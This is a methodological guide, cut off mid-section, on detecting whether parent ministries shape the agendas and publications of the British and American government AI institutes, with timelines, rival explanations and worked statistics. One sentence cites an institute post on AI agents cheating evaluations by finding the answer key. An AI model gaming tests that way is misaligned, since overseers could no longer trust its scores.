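# How to detect a parent ministry's influence on an AI institute's research agenda and publications

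## What the institutes are, whom they answer to, and what counts as influence

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, both called the "AI Safety Institute", and several other governments have since set up their own. Most of these institutes belong to a parent ministry, whose head answers for them and which usually also has the job of helping industry grow. A ministry that wants companies and public services to adopt AI quickly has a reason to care what its own testers find. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the ministry acts on that reason, because there is no public record of drafts, emails or studies that were never started.

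The institutes mainly carry out safety evaluations, in which staff give a model a set of tasks to see whether it can, for instance, help an attacker break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found three functions grouped around this testing: research, standards (guidelines and protocols for industry) and cooperation with companies and other governments. The UK institute, which has called itself the AI Security Institute since February 2025, tests leading models before their release, briefs policymakers, does its own research and gives out more than £15 million in grants. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The AI minister repeated that figure to Parliament in September when he argued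 for new security spending (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

Neither institute can ban a model. In the UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers said it would not be a regulator or be responsible for release decisions. The UK institute also cannot force a company to hand over a model for testing and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). An institute without legal powers works mainly through its findings and advice, so anyone who controls what it studies and publishes controls most of what it can achieve.

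### The British chain of command

From November 2023 to July 2026, the UK institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), an internal division rather than a separate legal body. Research teams answered to the institute's research leaders, who answered to its director. The director answered to the department's senior civil servants, who answered to the Secretary of State, who answered to Parliament. The institute also had a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and an advisory board, both outside this reporting line.

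Andy Burnham abolished DSIT within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, was to take over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Kanishka Narayan is the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). He now reports to Parliament on the institute's work.

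The institute also has direct access to the Prime Minister, without going through a department. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce. Burnham and Narayan both commented on the appointment in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November the institute's directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister, and No 10 published their letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The footer of the institute's own web page for the letter, dated 30 November, still placed the institute within DSIT, so an outsider who relied on the website to date the change of parent would be wrong by months.

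The law protects the institute's staff more than the institute itself. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must select civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, and a code forbids civil servants to "ignore inconvenient facts" when they advise. But ministers founded the institute with a policy paper, and a new prime minister reassigned it with an announcement.

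The institute gets its money, £66 million a year by its own account, from the government it advises. In a 2023 paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade if the institute showed a continuing need for it, but did not say how that need would be judged.

### The American chain of command

The US institute is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff answer to the unit's director, who answers to the head of NIST. The head of NIST answers to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. The Senate confirms the Secretary and the head of NIST, but not the unit's director. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named the first director in February 2024.

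The director's post offers little security. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. Raman, who would normally supervise the director, has done the job since. These facts suggest that the unit is less independent than the Associated Press implies by calling it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department.

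Commerce may no longer be the parent that matters most. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage the unit jointly with him, and that three of its senior staff would report to them. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the arrangement was informal. The sources are all unnamed, though two news organisations heard compatible accounts. If they are right, an outsider who looks only for pressure from Commerce will miss any pressure from the White House.

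The unit still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

### The dates

Any comparison of an institute's work "before" and "after" a political change depends on getting the change's date right.

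| Date | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | UK | DSIT founded; Michelle Donelan becomes technology secretary |
| April 2023 | UK | Government announces the taskforce that later becomes the institute |
| 1 November 2023 | US | AI Safety Institute announced; Gina Raimondo is Commerce Secretary |
| 2 November 2023 | UK | Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| 5 July 2024 | UK | Keir Starmer replaces Rishi Sunak; Peter Kyle replaces Donelan |
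| 20 January 2025 | US | Donald Trump replaces Joe Biden |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | New name: AI Security Institute |
| February 2025 | US | Howard Lutnick becomes Commerce Secretary |
| 3 June 2025 | US | New name: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 5 September 2025 | UK | Liz Kendall replaces Kyle |
| 20 July 2026 | UK | Andy Burnham replaces Starmer; Kendall leaves |
| 20–22 July 2026 | UK | DSIT abolished; institute assigned to the Cabinet Office |
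| Autumn 2026 | US | New name: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Sources disagree by a day on the date of the British handover. Stanciuc puts Burnham's arrival on 21 July, but Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, was reporting his appointments on the evening of the 20th. The date of the institute's transfer is less clear. The Cabinet Office said on 22 July that the transfer would happen, and by 7 September Narayan was issuing statements about the institute from the Cabinet Office. Work that the institute published in those seven weeks can't be clearly attributed to either parent ministry.

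### What each parent wants

Under the Starmer government, DSIT's published purpose was to "accelerate innovation, investment and productivity through world-class science" and to ensure that technologies were developed and deployed safely. The Cabinet Office says the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government exists to "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Ball (2026) observes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham has put the cost of living, devolution and social care ahead of Starmer's theme of growth through AI. But the ministry that now houses the institute is also in charge of getting the civil service to use AI. This conflict of aims has existed since the institute was created. In 2023 ministers split the original taskforce, moving its safety research to the institute and keeping its work on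 new public-sector uses of AI in DSIT, though both teams still had the same boss (Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

A parent with these aims is likely to welcome evidence that safeguards work, tools that help people buy AI with confidence, and anything that shows off British science. It is likely to be less pleased by a serious flaw in a product the government has just bought, research on job losses, or results that strengthen the case for binding rules. Bad news can also serve its aims. A frightening result about hackers, unlike one about a job centre's chatbot, can support a larger cyber budget without slowing AI purchases, and Narayan used the five-month doubling time in much that way.

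The American missions are more plainly commercial. The Commerce Department has a legal duty to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the country. NIST's mission is to use its work on measurement, standards and technology to support American innovation and "industrial competitiveness". In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it had joined a national programme, the Genesis Mission, "to Accelerate AI Innovation". Such a parent would probably favour voluntary standards that help American firms sell abroad, and tests that expose weaknesses in foreign models. It would probably be less keen on a report that names a dangerous fault in a leading American model, or on guidance that firms regard as a cost. But industry uses NIST's measurements because it trusts them, so a visibly slanted evaluation would damage that trust and make NIST less commercially useful.

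These are predictions about motive, and motive alone proves nothing. They are useful if an investigator writes them down before reading the institute's publications, because almost any pattern looks suspicious to someone who decides what to suspect afterwards. An institute's agreement with its parent's aims also doesn't show that anyone distorted its work. The UK institute's founding paper listed helping to "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI" as one of its tasks, so supporting adoption was part of the institute's job from the start.

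### Direction, interference and anticipation

A parent ministry has influence when the institute's agenda or publications differ from what they would have been if the ministry had no stake in the results. This definition covers three different kinds of conduct.

Direction is an open instruction from a minister about what the institute should work on, given within the minister's authority. For example, a minister might publish a letter asking the institute to assign half its testers to study attacks on the electricity grid and to end its work on AI in hiring. Anyone could then trace the change in the agenda to the letter.

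Interference is altering, delaying or suppressing findings for reasons other than quality, law or security. Suppose a team finishes a report showing that a chatbot the government is about to buy readily writes fraudulent emails. An official holds the report for five months, until the minister has signed the contract, then asks the team to remove the product's name. Nobody has found an error or raised a legal or security problem, so this is interference.

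Through anticipation, a ministry can influence research without giving any instruction. For example, a researcher planning next year's projects might leave out a study of AI and call-centre jobs because the minister has spent the summer opening AI call centres and the researcher expects trouble. If she tells nobody her reason, there is no email for an outsider to obtain, and the minister could truthfully deny having spoken to her.

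Direction can be entirely legitimate. The public elects governments to choose between uses of public money, and a minister who prefers research on cyberattacks to research on biased hiring software is making such a choice and can lose office over it. An institute that ignored its minister would be independent but unaccountable. If every ministerial priority counts as influence, every public laboratory in the world is under influence, so the term would be useless as an accusation. It is still useful as a fact to record, with blame judged separately, because direction changes what evidence exists. A reader who finds nothing from the institute on biased hiring software may conclude that the problem is small, not knowing that a minister ended the work. Direction can also achieve the same result as interference at lower risk, because a minister who stops a study early has no awkward findings to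 suppress later.

Official definitions make roughly the same distinction. In January 2022 a task force of the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Protecting the Integrity of Government Science*. President Biden had asked the task force to examine improper political interference in research and data collection, and the suppression or distortion of findings. The council's follow-up framework of January 2023 defined interference as inappropriate, scientifically unjustified intervention in the conduct, management, communication or use of science. Interference is political when political officials carry it out or political considerations motivate it. The definition does not include choosing priorities openly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to return to their policies of January 2021 while they wrote new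 ones, so the 2023 definition is still a useful standard but no longer binds the US institute.

The American definition is wider in one respect, because it covers research that is still under way. For example, a minister might privately ask the director to drop a topic before anyone has results. This is not interference in the narrow sense, because there is no finding to suppress, and it is not direction either, because direction is by definition open. Under the 2023 framework it could well be interference if the minister had no scientific reason. It is sensible to record such a case as undisclosed direction and to note the secrecy, since that is what needs explaining.

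Withholding a result is not necessarily interference. The UK institute tests AI models for weapons-related abilities with the help of the defence and intelligence services, and some of what it learns would be useful to people who want to cause harm. But "security" is also a convenient excuse for a delay that has another cause.

### Six routes

A parent ministry can exert influence at six points. Appointments and budgets usually leave dated public records, but a change of wording leaves none unless an earlier draft survives.

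- Agenda. The parent decides which questions the institute asks. DSIT did this openly in 2023, when it named four areas for early testing: abilities useful to malicious actors, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.
- Sign-off, meaning the approval that an output needs from someone outside the research team before publication. The founding paper contained a promise to make the institute's work "available to the world" and another to share test results "as appropriate". It named nobody to judge what is appropriate.
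- Timing. The publication lag is the time between finishing a piece of work and publishing it. A report that comes out after the contract or the vote has lost most of its value, even if every sentence is intact.
- Wording. Titles, summaries and press releases reach far more people than technical annexes do, and an official can soften a summary without touching the data. The institute's own name is wording too, and both governments have changed it.
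- Appointments. Whoever picks the director picks a set of priorities, and a quick dismissal teaches the remaining staff something about which priorities are safe. Posts held jointly with a minister's or prime minister's office, like Leung's until September 2026, bring political knowledge into the institute and may bring political preferences with it.
- Money. A parent can cut the total, attach conditions, or pay for one programme and starve another. At $10 million a year the US institute has little slack, so even a modest cut could end a whole line of testing without anyone having to say that the testing was unwelcome.

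## Listing the rival explanations before looking at the evidence

Anything an outsider notices along these six routes may have a cause other than the parent ministry. A report might be five months late because an official held it until the minister had signed a contract, or because two of its authors resigned, and an outsider would see the same delay either way. As with predictions about the ministry's motives, the remedy is to list the possible causes in advance and work out what evidence each would leave that the others would not.

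### Six rivals

The rival explanation hardest to separate from the ministry's influence is influence from the president's or prime minister's office, because a new leader usually brings in new ministers. Donald Trump and his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, took office within weeks of each other, so dates alone can't show which man wanted a later change. It helps to check whether bodies under other ministries changed too, because a president can instruct the energy and defence departments as well as Commerce, and a Commerce Secretary can't.

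Security agencies have their own reasons to keep findings secret. Trump wrote in his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations" that required departments to act together. The US institute leads only the unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and it works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. If a topic disappears from its publications, classified work on it may be continuing elsewhere.

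Confidentiality owed to AI companies can produce a pattern that looks political. Testing agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes what an institute publishes can stop cooperating. An institute needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. The NIST news list for 2026 includes an evaluation of one such Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an institute published harsh reports on Chinese open-weight models and nothing harsh about closed American ones, either a commerce ministry protecting its exporters or ordinary confidentiality could explain the pattern. Checking how the institute treats American open-weight models can help separate the two explanations, because confidentiality gives it no reason to keep quiet about them.

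An institute can also lose a topic because it lacks people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says the US government lacks sufficient capacity to deal with extreme AI threats and proposes a much larger institute. When Commerce renamed the institute in 2025, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. A general shortage should reduce both the work the ministry welcomes and the work it doesn't, though not evenly, since three resignations can eliminate a team of three. If the ministry caused the shortage by cutting resources, the shortage is no longer a rival explanation to ministry influence, and the investigator has to ask why the ministry cut them.

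Researchers also drop or delay work for scientific reasons. NIST's web page for the US institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post about AI agents cheating on evaluations. An agent that finds the answer key gets a meaningless high score, and a team that discovers this should hold back the result. It is suspicious if staff apply that standard only to results the ministry would dislike.

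The last rival explanation is that the whole field shifted. In May 2024 governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. By 2026 NIST was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. One ministry's influence poorly explains a change made by institutes under different ministries. But these governments talk to one another, and a powerful one can press the rest, so a shift that also appears in universities and companies is better evidence of a field-wide cause.

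| Rival explanation | Observation that would favour it over the parent's influence | Observation that would favour the parent |
|---|---|---|
| President's or prime minister's office | Bodies under other ministries make the same change within weeks | Only bodies under this ministry change |
| Security agencies | Only details useful to an attacker are missing | Harmless material, such as a study of job losses, is missing too |
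| Confidentiality owed to companies | Gaps match the models covered by company agreements | Awkward results on freely downloadable models are missing too |
| Lost staff or money | Output falls across most topics, soon after the departures or the cut | Unwelcome topics shrink while staffing holds steady |
| Institute's scientific judgement | Staff described the technical problem before anyone knew the result, or dropped welcome results for the same reason | Staff apply the stricter standard only to unwelcome results |
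| Shift common to the whole field | Institutes with other parents, universities and companies moved the same way at about the same time | The institute moved alone |

Several of these causes can operate at once. For example, a ministry might delay a report that a company's lawyers had already held for two months, so evidence that the lawyers delayed it would not rule out that the ministry did too.

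### Updating the odds

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule for revising them is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the parent had influence, divided by how probable it is if the parent had none. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers the odds of influence.

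The numbers in this example are illustrative. An investigator starts with a 20% chance that a ministry influences what its institute publishes. She finds that a report on chatbot fraud came out five months after the team finished it, and a week after the minister had bought the chatbot. She thinks that a company's confidentiality review had a 6% chance of causing such a delay, a staff shortage 3% and a technical recheck 1%, which makes 10% without any influence. If the ministry does meddle, the same causes still apply, and she thinks the meddling would add 20 percentage points, making 30%. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 10 = 3. Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of influence.

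Now suppose she learns that the institute lost a third of its staff that spring. She increases the figure for a staff shortage from 3% to 13%, which raises the two totals to 40% and 20%. The ratio falls to 2 and the chance of influence to 33%. If she had originally considered only the technical recheck and left out the other two ordinary causes, she would have compared 21% with 1%, obtained a ratio of 21, and put the chance of influence at 84%.

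Nobody can measure these percentages precisely, and reasonable people will start from different priors. With a ratio of 3, someone who began at 5% ends at about 14%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 75%. Publishing the ratio and the reasons for it is therefore more useful than publishing a final probability, because readers can apply the ratio to their own prior and dispute particular numbers.

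### Evidence that shares a source

An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent of one another both if the ministry had influence and if it did not. Evidence about governments is often not independent, because many reports can come from one person.

Suppose a former employee tells a newspaper that the ministry asked for the delay. Former employees can be mistaken or bitter, so suppose such a story would appear in 40% of cases where the ministry had influence and in 10% of cases where it had none. The story is then four times as likely if the ministry had influence, which would raise a 20% chance of influence to 50%. Two more newspapers then interview the same person and run the same story. Treating the three stories as independent would give a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise the 20% to 94%.

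The correct calculation for two pieces of evidence, A and B, is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

Once the first story is out, other newspapers are likely to follow it up whether or not it is true. The ratios for the second and third stories are therefore close to 1, and the chance of influence stays near 50%. The chance would rise if the third newspaper had obtained an email in which the official asked for the delay, because the email doesn't depend on the employee's memory or honesty.

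An investigator should group evidence by its original source before counting it, which is hard when the sources are anonymous. For example, readers can't tell whether The Information and the Associated Press spoke to the same people about White House control over the US institute's staff.

Changes that share a cause, like reports that share a witness, are not independent evidence. A single instruction can alter a hundred web pages, which together are evidence of only that instruction.

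### The US institute's new name in 2026

In autumn 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name could reflect the Commerce Department's commercial mission, since "innovation" now comes before "standards" and "super intelligence" may have been chosen for its commercial appeal.

But the term came from President Trump, who signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. He directed all executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Statutes, regulations and documents already issued keep their wording. For now,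 "SI" covers the same systems that federal law already defined as AI, so the new term does not change what the institute tests. That could change, because Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition.

NIST acted quickly. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a general web page on the subject that dates from 2017, had its new title by the afternoon of 30 September. Departments that have nothing to do with Commerce made the same change:

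- The State Department sent staff a cable that applied the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*.
- The Pentagon turned its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office into the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).
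- NASA began changing its communications and digital systems, as Dinner (2026) described in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

Officials mostly followed the order, although Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduced a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Trump had called people who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so an institute in any department would probably have changed its name.

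Suppose the chance of the new name was 95% if Commerce shapes the institute's work and 90% if it does not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.06, which would raise a 20% chance of influence to 21%. The new name, the "SI" in the institute's mission statement, NIST's retitled page and the institute's draft guidance on "SI-Driven Uplift" all follow from Trump's order, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

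Some details of the change do not follow from the order. Simple substitution would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so somebody chose to put innovation first. That might reflect Commerce's priorities, but the chosen name also keeps the old acronym with one extra letter, which is reason enough for the choice.

A change in the mission statement is a better lead. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the text that Commerce issued at the 2025 renaming. In that text, the institute was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organisations to help industry develop voluntary standards. The 2026 version replaces those names with "NIST staff". The order on terminology did not require that edit, but an internal reorganisation could explain it.

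An institute may also publish less about itself after a name change. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to publish more about its renamed office, as it did under the old name. It is therefore worth saving an institute's old pages and comparing them with the new ones line by line. Anyone who searches only for "AI" will miss documents the US institute has written since the order.

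The renaming of June 2025 is stronger evidence about Commerce. Lutnick announced it himself, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. According to SSTI, the institute's priorities changed along with its name. Trump had not yet ordered every agency to adopt new vocabulary, so a general order doesn't explain the change. This was direction, because the head of the parent department made the decision openly. Two rival explanations remain. The idea may have come from the White House, since the statement begins "Under the direction of President Trump", or Commerce may have followed the British government, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier.

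### Two common errors

Some changes after an election are legitimate direction and others would have happened anyway, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat them all as interference. Timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because governments change ministers so often. By early December 2026 the UK institute had existed for 37 months, about 27 of which fell within a year after a change of prime minister or technology secretary. Nearly three-quarters of changes made at random times would therefore have come within a year after a political change. Even if a meddling ministry always acted within that year, the timing would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 (37 ÷ 27). A narrower prediction is more informative, such as that the institute will drop a particular topic within a month of the arrival of a minister who has attacked that topic.

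The lack of a written order doesn't prove independence either. Staff may anticipate what the ministry wants without being told, and an official can ask for a delay by telephone. Even where a written order exists, much of the pressure may be visible only inside the agency. At NASA, Trump's order was public, but Dinner needed internal documents and recordings of meetings to show how hard senior officials were pushing staff to speed up the changes.

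A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against influence if it was likely to find proof of any influence that existed. Suppose public records would reveal an order in only 10% of the cases where a ministry had influence. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers a 20% chance of influence to about 18%. Now suppose an inspector who could read every email and question staff would find proof in 80% of such cases. Finding nothing would then have a ratio of 0.2 and lower the same 20% chance to about 5%. Anyone who reports finding no order should therefore say which records they searched and whether an order would have been likely to appear in them.

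## Measuring whether published priorities moved after a change of government

Outsiders can rarely read a ministry's emails, but they can compare the priorities its institute published before and after a change of government. This comparison can establish whether the stated priorities moved, roughly when, and how far, but not who moved them. The result is a single observation, which the investigator still has to weigh against the rival explanations.

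### Collecting dated texts

The first step is to choose which kinds of document to compare, then gather every example of each kind from before and after the change of government. Founding papers, research agendas, partner agreements, job advertisements and archived web pages are all useful, but comparing one kind with another can be misleading because they serve different purposes. For example, lawyers write partner agreements to bind the signatories, while press officers write announcements for newspapers, so differences between a 2023 agreement and a 2026 press release would mostly reflect the type of document rather than a change in priorities.

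Job advertisements are an easily overlooked sign of an institute's priorities. An institute that advertises for three specialists in hiring discrimination has committed salaries to the subject, which is stronger evidence of priority than a sentence in a strategy. Employers often take advertisements down when the post closes, so somebody has to save them before then.

The investigator should fix the cut-off date at this stage too. There are at least three candidates for the US institute: Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, Lutnick's arrival as Commerce Secretary in February, and the renaming on 3 June. Trying all three and reporting whichever gives the largest drop makes it more likely that a chance drop will be reported as a finding.

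Researchers need to know when a web page's wording was written, which may differ from the date shown on the page. NIST's general page on "Super intelligence" still has its original date of June 2017, so a researcher who sorted pages by creation date would conclude that NIST was writing about super intelligence nine years before it did. In the invitation to join its AI consortium, NIST says that a first review of applicants "will begin in June 2026", but also mentions "super intelligence technologies", a term that Trump did not impose until late September. Somebody evidently updated the wording without updating the date. Researchers can avoid this error by using copies with a capture date, such as those in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public store of old web pages.

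### Choosing topics to code

A topic code is a label for a passage, with a written rule for when to apply it. The codes should follow from the predictions about what the ministry wants. Before reading the texts, the investigator should write the codes down and preferably give a dated copy to someone else. For a commerce ministry, the codes might look like this.

| Code | Apply it to | Do not apply it to |
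|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests of how far AI helps an attacker | Routine protection of office computers |
| Unfair treatment | AI that disadvantages people by race, sex, age or wealth | A model's political opinions |
| Synthetic content | Labelling, detecting or tracing text and images made by AI | Ordinary factual errors by a chatbot |
| Foreign models | Tests of systems from rival countries | Joint work with allied institutes |
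| Adoption and trade | Helping firms sell AI or organisations use it | Safety advice to people who already use it |

The second row is needed because "bias" has several meanings. It can refer to a hiring tool marking down women, a chatbot leaning left, or a measurement error that always goes in the same direction. If an agency stopped studying bias in hiring tools and started studying whether chatbots lean left, a count of the word "bias" might not change.

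Counting words is still the quickest method, and it works well when a subject has one usual name. In a 2021 *PLoS ONE* study, Nost and colleagues compared archived copies of thousands of US environmental agency web pages from 2016 and 2020. They estimated that use of the term "climate change" fell by 38%. They also found that the public had lost access to as much as a fifth of the Environmental Protection Agency's website. Comparing the same page at two dates can detect edits, but a deleted page has no later version to compare, so deletions need their own count. A reader could not tell from either figure whether officials had moved the same material under another name, such as "extreme weather".

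The same method would go badly wrong on American texts about AI written after September 2026. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make a model misbehave or give up its data. NIST's announcement refers throughout to "SI systems". A search for "AI" would wrongly suggest that NIST had lost interest in attacks on AI, when it had just added an index of attacks on agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Coders can avoid this error by classifying texts by subject rather than by keyword.

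### Checking agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people should code the passages separately, because one person's judgement may drift towards the expected answer. Ideally neither coder knows which government a passage comes from, which means removing dates and officials' names and, in the American case, replacing both "AI" and "SI" with a neutral term.

Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, since two people who rarely apply a code will agree on most passages by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

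κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them applied the code. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

In an invented example, two coders read 50 passages and decide whether each one concerns unfair treatment.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
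|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 10 | 5 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 32 |

The two coders agree on 42 of the 50 passages, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.84. The first coder answered yes for 15 passages (30%) and the second for 13 (26%). By chance, both would answer yes for 0.30 × 0.26 = 7.8% of passages and no for 0.70 × 0.74 = 51.8%, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.596. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.596) ÷ (1 − 0.596), or about 0.60. Many researchers want 0.7 or 0.8 before they rely on a code. The coders should discuss the eight passages they disagreed on, tighten the rule, and test it on new passages.

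Kappa behaves oddly when a topic is rare, as a topic that a ministry dislikes may become. Suppose each coder finds the topic in one of the 50 passages, but they pick different passages. They agree on 48 of the 50, or 96%, yet kappa is about −0.02. The low value is justified because the coders never agreed that the topic was present. But with so few instances, changing one decision would move kappa a long way, so it is better to print the disputed passages and let readers judge them.

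### Comparing the two periods

The obvious comparison is to subtract the average share of passages on a topic before the change of government from the average share afterwards. This can mislead if the topic was already in decline. For example, unfair treatment might account for 30% of passages in an institute's first quarter, and that share might fall by two percentage points every quarter for four years, with a change of government halfway through. The average would be 23% for the first eight quarters and 7% for the last eight. The difference looks like a large effect of the change of government, but the share fell at the same rate before and after it.

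An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the old trend and asking whether the series departed from it:

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + e(t)

Y(t) is the topic's share in quarter t, and T is the quarter in which the government changed. D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The starting level is a, and the original trend is b. The two numbers of interest are c, the sudden jump when the government changed, and d, the change in slope afterwards. The variation that the other terms don't explain is e(t). In the invented example, b is −2 and both c and d are zero, so the method correctly finds no effect.

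The equation assumes the old trend would probably have continued, and nobody can estimate a trend from a few points. The US institute was less than 15 months old when Trump took office, which leaves about five quarters before the change, and it had barely begun work in the first. Neighbouring quarters also tend to resemble each other because projects last longer than three months. Standard error estimates treat the quarters as unrelated, so they make the result look more certain than it is.

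Difference-in-differences brings in a comparison institute, a similar body that did not go through the same political change:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

A is the institute under study and B is the comparison. If A's share of work on unfair treatment fell from 30% to 10%, and B's fell from 28% to 20%, the estimated effect is −20 − (−8), or −12 percentage points. The other eight points are the decline that A would probably have seen anyway. With many observations, researchers usually estimate the same quantity by regression:

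Y(i,t) = a + b·G(i) + c·P(t) + d·G(i)·P(t) + e(i,t)

G(i) is 1 for the institute whose government changed and 0 for the comparison, P(t) is 1 after the change and 0 before it, and d is the effect.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the two institutes' priorities would otherwise have moved in parallel. An investigator can check whether they did in earlier quarters, but not whether they would have continued to. Britain is an awkward comparison for the United States because it changed its own government in July 2024 and dropped "safety" from its institute's name within a month of Trump's inauguration. If British ministers were partly following Washington, subtracting the British change would remove some of the American effect along with the field-wide trend.

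### When there are only a few documents

Most institutes publish far too few agendas or agreements for either regression, but a permutation test can work with a small number of documents. Suppose an investigator counts the duties that concern unfair treatment in four job advertisements from before the change of government and four from after it. The early advertisements contain 6, 5, 7 and 4 such duties, and the later ones contain 1, 2, 3 and 0, so the average falls by four. There are 70 ways to divide eight advertisements into two groups of four, and only the real division gives a fall that large. If the date made no difference, the chance of such a fall would therefore be 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

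The 1.4% concerns only whether the fall was luck; it is not the probability that the ministry had no influence. A budget cut or a field-wide shift would give the same figure. The test also treats the advertisements as interchangeable, which they are not if a human resources office wrote one and copied it three times.

Even this test cannot help when there are very few documents. One agreement from before a change and two from after it can be arranged in only three ways, so the strongest possible contrast could not give a p-value below 1 in 3. The right method is then to read the agreements side by side, which can be very informative. Officials revising an old agreement start from its text, so each altered phrase is something a person chose to alter, and sampling error is no longer the concern. The remaining questions are who made the choice and whether any work changed with it.

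### The American consortium agreement, 2023 to 2026

The longest American series of this kind comes from a consortium that NIST created alongside the US institute so that companies, universities and other organisations could help work out how to measure AI. It grew from about 200 members to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that federal laboratories use for joint work with outsiders. The agreement has had three versions: the December 2023 original, a revision NIST sent out in March 2025, and an amendment that followed the consortium's relaunch in May 2026.

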